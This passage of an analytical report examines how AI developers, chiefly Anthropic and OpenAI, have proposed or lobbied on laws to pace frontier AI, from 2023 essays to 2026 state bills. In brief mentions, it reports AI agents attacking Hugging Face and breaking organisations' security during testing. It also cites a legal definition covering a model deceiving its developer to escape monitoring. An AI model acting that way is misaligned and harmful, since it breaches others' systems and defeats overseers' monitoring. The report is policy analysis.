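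Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, provided that developers spent it on safety. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

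The Anthropic CEO's plan had three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators and asked governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also adopt the evaluators.

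Amodei named no agency, penalty or date for the steps that would slow anybody down, which is odd given that his warning was measured in months. The evaluators are a sensible place to begin because they would make a later limit easier to verify, but on their own they only monitor the race. Amodei also said that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead in AI without costing developers their commercial advantage. A developer forced to race would ask for both. Binding every company equally is enough to protect commercial advantage. Preserving a lead over China, however, requires a rule that is stricter on China than on the United States.

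### Anthropic's proposal of 30 November

In the second part of the essay, which he published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei filled in much of what was missing. He proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover only frontier developers. The Spanish-language technology paper Diario TI describes them in detail in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

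- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, not just when they released it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases.
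- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- **Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power.

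The power over training and internal use closes the gap in his June proposal. The waiting period would also limit speed directly, since AI's growing ability to help build its successor is the main reason he gives for the recent acceleration. If regulators enforced it, a developer could no longer gain an advantage by immediately using each new model to help build the next. The principle on pacing is harder to judge because he left the thresholds to a qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As with OpenAI's licences in 2023, nobody can say how much it would slow developers until the thresholds are set.

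Anthropic also took some steps alone. For its next model, it delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial when American frontier developers were rarely more than a few months apart. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

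Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. A company forced to race would behave this way, though some critics may see hypocrisy in it. A company that wanted to race might adopt the two-week wait for publicity, but it would have no reason to ask Congress for another two months unless it was sure that Congress would refuse.

When Anthropic asked for binding rules in November, Washington had passed no such law, and President Trump had opposed a slowdown. But Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern had made safety legislation more likely, according to *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The request was therefore riskier than it would have been a year earlier. The same facts also allow a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic expected a law and wanted to help write it.

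*Same Song, New Ticker* doubts whether the voluntary steps cost Anthropic anything, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, as a business risk, and that its new products kept arriving on schedule. The blog accepts that the delay happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It notes that the shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the essay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

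In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts the aims of the rules but questions whether they would constrain developers. He worries that a determined company could easily game a mandatory risk report. He also says that the developers who promised to admit evaluators have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the one step that Anthropic and OpenAI could take without government action is already falling short, which is a fair argument for making it compulsory. Amodei himself argues against trusting technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

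Mowshowitz also asks Amodei to say directly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, the question Hassabis faced at Davos. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not, in which case Amodei should say so and base his case on reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. Anthropic would then be moving fast because its rivals force it to, but building the technology by choice. These positions are compatible, but they imply support for different rules.

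Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a stricter rule than Amodei's, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reports that Casar answered Amodei by saying that laws were better than blog posts, though Amodei had described a law.

Amodei's approach to China relies mainly on restricting its access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, and he and OpenAI both backed three export bills. Developers would want rules that slow only a rival whether or not their race arguments are sincere. But Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to leave room for reasonable precautions, and if export controls protect that lead, American developers have less reason to fear a law that slows them all.

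### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, the safeguards would mainly concern whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

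They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is about eight. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that developers could not go below until they had met the safety conditions.

Rivals will struggle to agree on a limit if they cannot compare their models, so an agreed number is attractive, but this one has problems. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

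Altman and Brockman made the race argument clearly in the essay, writing that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". As an example, they cited September, when OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. They said the pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. They proposed that developers set the standards themselves, but they named nobody to check compliance, no penalty for a breach and no start date, and they gave governments no specific role.

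That does not follow from their complaint, because if caution puts a company at a disadvantage, so does keeping a standard that a rival quietly ignores. Altman and his co-founders recognized this in 2023, when they wanted an authority with inspectors, and Pachocki did in September, when he looked to laws or international agreements to impose the safety bars. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal was more specific than either about what to measure, but less specific about who would enforce it.

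Altman described it as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he also wrote that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". OpenAI had already made real sacrifices by pausing and by agreeing to publish figures that its competitors would like to see. These acts of unilateral restraint show that a developer can hold back for a while without falling out of the race, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would accept a rule that it could not later abandon.

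### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Nvidia

The other large companies have been much less specific. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that international oversight might start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and that an equivalent of the IAEA might one day audit AI projects. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists him among those who expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. These statements and his answer at Davos make him one of the more consistent supporters of joint restraint in the industry. But he has left the timing open, and his support has not committed Google to any limit of its own.

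In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that called for every lab to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a binding moratorium. Four months later, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have given up on the pause and felt forced to race, or he may have wanted the pause so that he could catch up.

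In September 2026 Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this did not commit him to any policy. It also reports his view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model might prevent some misuse, but companies would still race to develop models internally, where outsiders could see less of what they were doing.

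Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed this kind of rule altogether. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. He thought fears of catastrophe were badly exaggerated, so the sincerity test hardly applies to him. It applies more readily to Zuckerberg, whose wish to slow geopolitical rivals amounts to a rule for the other side only. Meta's current chief scientist, however, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so views within the company have differed.

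Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang said developers make AI safe by working in the open. He has an obvious interest in the debate, since one of the bills Amodei backed in November would stop Nvidia selling its more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. But Huang has not claimed that he would welcome restraint if his rivals agreed to it too. The table compares the requests of speakers who did make similar claims or who asked for limits on everyone.

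| Call | Whom it would bind | Who would enforce it | When it would start | Cost to the speaker at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate testimony, 16 May 2023 | Developers above an unstated level of capability | A new licensing agency | No date | Little, with no threshold set |
| OpenAI, 22 May 2023 | Projects far beyond the systems of the time, worldwide | An international inspecting authority | "Eventually", after voluntary steps | None |
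| Altman, Senate hearing, 8 May 2025 | American developers, lightly and without prior approval | The federal government | No date | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody yet; an option to slow or pause | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power | A government with power to block releases, using outside testers | At once | Money to back the proposal |
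| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody yet; tools for a later slowdown | Not stated | Not stated | Almost none |
| Pachocki, 6 September 2026 | All frontier developers | Auditors or agencies, under law or treaty | Voluntary slowdowns first | Slower training of some models |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Frontier developers in democracies, then other countries | Embedded evaluators to check; no enforcer named for the limits | Evaluators at once, the rest undated | Access for evaluators |
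| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Frontier developers under US law | Regulators with power to block training, internal use and release | When Congress acts | A delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026 | All frontier developers, by shared standards | Nobody named | No date | The September pause and published perplexity figures |

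## How have developers treated state and European AI laws?

Chief executives can call for regulation in general terms, but a bill has specific wording, a defined set of companies it covers and a date for a vote. Since 2022, the European Union and several American states have drafted laws for frontier developers, and the companies have written to legislators asking for changes.

Each of these laws applies to all the main American rivals. None limits how fast AI may develop, and most mainly require companies to publish documents, so a developer's support for them is weak evidence that its race arguments are sincere. Opposition is harder to explain, since a small burden on every competitor leaves none of them behind.

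Much of the opposition came from trade associations, which lobby for many companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), for example, represents Amazon, Google and Meta. Members fund this lobbying, so they share responsibility for it, but an association's letter is weaker evidence of what a company wants than a letter from the company itself.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Legislators then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could put to almost any use. OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that such a model was not high-risk in itself, according to documents that TIME obtained from the Commission and reported on in June 2023. TIME also reported that Google and Microsoft had lobbied for lighter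 duties on large AI providers. The draft that the European Parliament adopted, also in June 2023, did not class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

The report appeared five weeks after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and many readers saw hypocrisy in it. The contrast is less sharp because OpenAI did this lobbying before Altman went to the Senate, and the licences he later proposed were for models well beyond GPT-3. But in May 2023, days after that hearing, Altman also said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, counts the remark as a public threat. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the European Commission, so he is not a neutral observer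 of companies that lobbied it.

The argument over rules for general-purpose models lasted until the end of 2023. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the rules, mostly without opposing them in public, while France and Germany took up the objections of their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. There is no sign that Anthropic lobbied against the rules.

The EU AI Act as passed requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document how the model works and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and companies that breach them can be fined. The Act also covers Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so it binds more of the relevant rivals than any American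 state can.

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to show developers how to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers must obey the Act but can choose whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

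xAI's choice fits the race argument quite well, because that chapter is the one about catastrophic risk. Meta's refusal is harder to read. The Act binds Meta anyway, so the company did not escape the rules by refusing, but it gave up an agreed way of showing that it followed them. The signatories' record is mixed too. Nemitz cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had shaped the code while experts were drafting it. He says that the result was much weaker, with softer obligations on copyright and discrimination. Neither of those subjects has much to do with the speed of frontier development.

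### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that few companies could reach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*, developers' main duties would have been to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, undergo an outside audit every year from 2026, and report safety incidents. If a model caused a disaster, the quality of the protocol would have affected the developer's liability.

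An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required developers to set up governance programmes before training began and to assess a model's risks before using or releasing it. A new state division would have overseen these requirements. Because this version covered use as well as release, it would have applied to some of the race that takes place inside companies, unlike Amodei's June 2026 proposal.

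Google registered its opposition to the bill unless the legislature amended it, and Meta registered "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Local News Matters quotes stronger language from the companies' letters, in which Meta claimed the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and Google claimed it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, which Meta was then releasing for anyone to download and alter. A developer has little control over what others do with such a model, so liability for the results was a bigger problem for Meta than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

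OpenAI waited until 21 August 2024, when the bill was close to a final vote, to write to Wiener. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told him that the United States needed "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". Kwon's main reasons were that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise, and that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (OpenAI, 2024).

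Wiener replied that OpenAI did not "criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but did not say that any particular duty was too heavy or badly drafted. Wiener also pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not by itself have exempted a company.

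Kwon's letter makes little sense as an argument about American competitors, since the bill would have slowed Google and Anthropic too. It is at least coherent as an argument about China, which Kwon did mention. But the year before, Altman had accepted that a new agency should be able to revoke an American company's licence, which would have been a much bigger handicap than an annual audit.

Anthropic, by contrast, sent legislators a "Support If Amended" letter in July. It asked them to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence, so that the state would punish developers whose poor precautions led to a disaster instead of telling them in advance which precautions to take. The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's amendments. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was better, "to the point where we believe its benefits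 likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Amodei's letter was lukewarm, and Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill. He praised the requirement to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, noting that nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about theirs. He thought a company like Anthropic could manage the cost of compliance. But he was uneasy that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred, which Anthropic (2024) called "a vector for overreach". He also complained that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and that people could abuse the whistleblower protections.

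Anthropic was the only large developer to help the bill advance, but its amendments weakened the bill by removing most of the state's power to act early. A company that feared a reckless rival would want the state to have that power, because damages after a catastrophe come too late to restrain the rival. Anthropic thought it too early for officials to prescribe precautions, though Amodei expected detailed rules to make more sense "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". His own position later changed roughly as he had forecast.

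Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, wrote in August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. He was the only head of a frontier developer to say so plainly. Trade associations continued to oppose the bill. In a coalition letter of 23 August, published by CCIA (2024), business groups acknowledged that the amendments had addressed some of their concerns, but wrote that the bill still created "untenable liability risks" and would stop developers releasing large open models. Google and Meta are members of CCIA, so their opposition to the bill went further than their own registered positions suggest.

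Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Nemitz credits OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress with helping to secure the veto.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a lighter bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report when they launch a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. As defined in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, such an incident could be a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it. The law also protects whistleblowers.

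Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helps small companies, but it also lets a well-funded newcomer train a frontier model with fewer duties than established developers until its revenue passes $500 million.

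Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025 without naming the bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and already had a safety agreement with a federal agency, so the change would have left it with hardly any new duties.

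Lehane warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 law that many Californians blame for slow house-building. He also made the race argument, writing that Chinese companies "are unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He compared such burdens to hampering California's aerospace industry during the Space Race.

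The comparison would be stronger if SB 53 had required more. It makes companies publish what they do about catastrophic risk. OpenAI already did much of this, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would help China take the lead. Lehane's objection to duplication was more convincing, since overlapping paperwork burdens companies without making anyone safer.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Like OpenAI, it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but its announcement said that powerful AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, which is consistent with its letters on SB 1047. Anthropic's first clear endorsement thus went to a bill that required very little of it, and the company itself said the bill would formalise what it and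 other developers were already doing.

Most of the industry still opposed the bill. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw it as the first step down a slippery slope, and a policy analyst for Chamber of Progress, a trade group, complained that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". But after the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction despite areas for improvement. Newsom signed it that month.

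OpenAI now presents itself as more supportive of SB 53 than it did in its letter. In September 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "has supported" the law. That may be true since Newsom signed it, but before then OpenAI formally advised him to let companies like OpenAI satisfy it by other means. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, 2026). In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had broken through during development or testing. Had this duty existed in July, it would have applied to OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for proposing it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected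 that the duty might also hinder competitors.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-sponsored, passed the legislature in June 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines. Its final version resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Anthropic did not back the act when it passed the legislature. Co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position but that the act was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark" because he had written the act to exclude small companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Anthropic had called for federal transparency standards that month, so its objection was to this particular text. Still, it was an odd time to withhold support,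 because the rest of the industry was pushing hard against the act and Anthropic's own proposal was stalled in Washington.

OpenAI, Google and Meta did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Associations that represent some of these companies opposed the act, including CCIA, Tech:NYC (which represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and the AI Alliance (to which Meta belongs). Google and Meta could therefore fight the act without defending that choice under their own names. OpenAI later listed the act and SB 53 among the laws it had supported.

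### Illinois, and a split over Massachusetts

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had changed its approach to state AI laws. It had earlier joined Google and Meta in supporting a federal moratorium on them, but Congress had not passed one. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes Lehane's new plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI would encourage states to pass similar laws until they amounted to a national standard.

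The first big test was Illinois's SB 315, which adds a yearly outside audit to the transparency and reporting duties of the Californian and New York laws. The auditor checks that a frontier developer is following its own safety framework and making the disclosures the law requires. OpenAI endorsed the bill, although the audit went further than anything in California's SB 53 and the company could have stayed quiet. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had clashed with OpenAI over SB 53, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised.

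Politico also notes that the laws OpenAI favours are generally more permissive than safety advocates would like and would give the company a stable legal framework. Under SB 315, a company with weak safety promises can pass the audit by keeping them. If OpenAI is worried that a less careful rival will go ahead, this audit will do little to stop that rival.

In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should agree on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts with access to classified information. Eight days later, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that included technical reviews.

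OpenAI would have had little to object to in the original Massachusetts bill. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, it required safety frameworks, allowed the attorney general to sue developers that broke the rules, and set up a commission to consider whether to make developers hire outside auditors. The version the Senate approved on 23 July 2026 went further by requiring independent evaluators to assess, at least once every 120 days, whether a developer's frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. The evaluators would judge the danger independently of the developer's framework, and their findings would be public. The bill also required a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

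Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", but OpenAI opposed its 120-day reviews. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also objected that the reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared.

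Google opposed the reviews too. The Information first reported the split in early September, in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. According to Drecksler's (2026) summary of that article, in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, so nobody could be sure of the results or of what counted as compliance. OpenAI wrote to the legislators on 18 and 19 August asking them to copy Illinois instead.

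Google's objection is the most serious. A test without an agreed method can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one, and two evaluators might disagree about the same model. OpenAI's point about cyber defence also deserves some weight, given what its own agents had done in July. But any delay from the reviews would also affect Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI would lose no ground to either. The bill did not allow the state to use the findings to halt development, so a company that objected to it would probably have objected much more to an actual limit on the speed of development.

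Anthropic's support for these reviews was stronger evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53, because outsiders would have examined its own models several times a year. However, Anthropic has less reason to fear the reviews than some rivals do, since its own policy already commits it to publishing regular risk reports.

On 9 September Lehane listed "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts" among the measures that OpenAI had supported. OpenAI did support the yearly audit, but three weeks earlier it had asked legislators to drop the reviews that made the bill unusual. In early September the section was before a conference committee, in which members of the two chambers settle the differences between their versions.

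### California in the autumn of 2026

In his September post, Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills that the legislature had passed but Newsom had not yet signed. "Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past," he wrote, attributing the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He added that with stakes so high, "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good".

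- **SB 813** sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, risk assessments, outside audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- **AB 1864** makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, so that it is harder to order the ingredients of a biological weapon.

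Lehane did change his position on SB 813. In July he wanted states to keep out of technical assessment, and by September he accepted that California could build up a corps of assessors if Congress did not act. But none of the four bills slows a frontier developer. Two regulate auditors and assessors, and one regulates gene-synthesis companies. The fourth, on children's chatbots, does impose duties on OpenAI, which wrote to Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" the measure (OpenAI, 2026). That bill does not affect who trains the most powerful model.

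Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported on 10 September that the governor had signed a series of AI safety bills that both companies supported. Eight days later, in executive order N-9-26, he asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, further safeguards for the most powerful systems. The order created no new duties for developers, but it prompted both companies to say in writing how a government should stop a dangerous model.

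Anthropic answered on 15 October in a letter to Governor Newsom. It wrote that if an independent review found that a model posed a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general could ask the court to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian-language comparison of the two companies' proposals.

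Developers would also have to publish risk reports at least every six months, covering internal models much more capable than their public ones. A common fund run by the state would pay the evaluators, so that none depended on the goodwill of the company it was checking.

In 2024 Anthropic worried that SB 1047 let the attorney general go to court before any harm had occurred. Two years later it asked for that power and wanted it to cover training. The company can say it foresaw the change, since Amodei wrote in his 2024 letter that he expected stricter rules to make sense within two or three years. But California might have had an early version of the power by 2026 if Anthropic and the bill's opponents had not objected to it in 2024. Anthropic also sent its later letter while preparing to list its shares, when most companies would rather not suggest that a court should be able to stop their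 main product.

In its reply on 20 October, OpenAI said it wanted the law to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. It preferred that term to "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Stopping a danger might mean halting a training run, isolating an agent, cutting off its access to tools or the network, or suspending a service. OpenAI wanted duties divided among developers, cloud providers and the companies that deploy the models, according to what each controls. It pointed out that a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open model running on other people's computers.

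It also supported technical assessments, separate from the yearly audit, whenever serious risks appeared in training, testing or internal use. Two months earlier, it had asked Massachusetts to leave out that kind of review. However, it wanted California to work out common standards with NIST, the federal standards institute, which would partly address Google's objection.

Anthropic opposed any requirement to build switches that shut down a whole model, because it thought disabling one agent or cutting off one customer would work better. Both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted ways to contain a problem at different levels and wider reporting of incidents. They differed more on who decides when to stop a system. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have a legal duty to stop a dangerous system, but they would usually be the first to judge whether it was dangerous. Under Anthropic's proposal, a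 public official could take that decision to a judge.

A developer that worries about reckless rivals should prefer Anthropic's version, because a reckless company is the one most likely to decide that its model is fine. The weakness of Anthropic's plan is speed, since an independent review and a court hearing could take weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face was over in a few days. A state could reasonably adopt both proposals.

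The table gives each company's own position on each law. A dash does not imply neutrality, since companies often let their trade associations take a position on a bill for them.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Musk or xAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | – | Lobbied for lighter rules, 2022–23 | Lobbied for lighter rules, 2022–23 | Lobbied against the rules, 2023 | – | Duties apply from August 2025 |
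| EU Code of Practice | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Refused, 2025 | Signed the safety chapter only, 2025 | In use since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | "Support if amended", July 2024; cautiously favourable, August 2024 | Opposed, August 2024 | Opposed unless amended, 2024 | "Concerns", 2024 | In favour, August 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Asked for other ways to comply, August 2025; said it had supported the law, September 2026 | – | "Step in the right direction" after passage, September 2025 | – | Signed, September 2025 |
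| New York RAISE Act | No official position, with criticism, June 2025 | Said it had supported the law, September 2026 | – | – | – | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | Endorsed, May 2026 | – | – | – | Passed, 2026 |
| Massachusetts 120-day reviews | In favour, August 2026 | Opposed, August 2026 | Opposed, by September 2026 | – | – | Passed by the Senate, July 2026; in conference committee, September 2026 |
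| Four Californian bills | Reported as a supporter of the bills Newsom signed, September 2026 | Endorsed, August and September 2026 | – | – | – | Newsom signed a series of AI bills, September 2026 |
| California consultation on halting models | Court orders, 15 October 2026 | Mandatory shutdown mechanisms, 20 October 2026 | – | – | – | Agencies' recommendations due 16 November 2026 |

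## How have developers treated federal AI bills in the United States?

A company that dislikes having different AI laws in different states can ask Congress for a single federal law. Such a law would bind every American frontier developer, so a company that races only because of its American competitors should want a strong one. But much of the lobbying in Washington has been about whether Congress should override state laws and what, if anything, should replace them.

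### The attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz changed the ban into a funding condition, so states that regulated AI risked losing federal money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that this worried people in Cruz's own state, which had an AI law due to take effect in 2026. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the provision "federal overreach" and said that Texas would be unable to enforce its protections against AI-generated child pornography.

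OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a moratorium on state AI regulation. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign in favour of it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. One of the group's advertisements quoted a manufacturer saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". Amazon complained about the patchwork of state laws in its submission to the government that year but did not ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in theirs.

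Anthropic then lobbied members of Congress to vote against the bill, which irritated White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the defeat to disagreements among Republicans.

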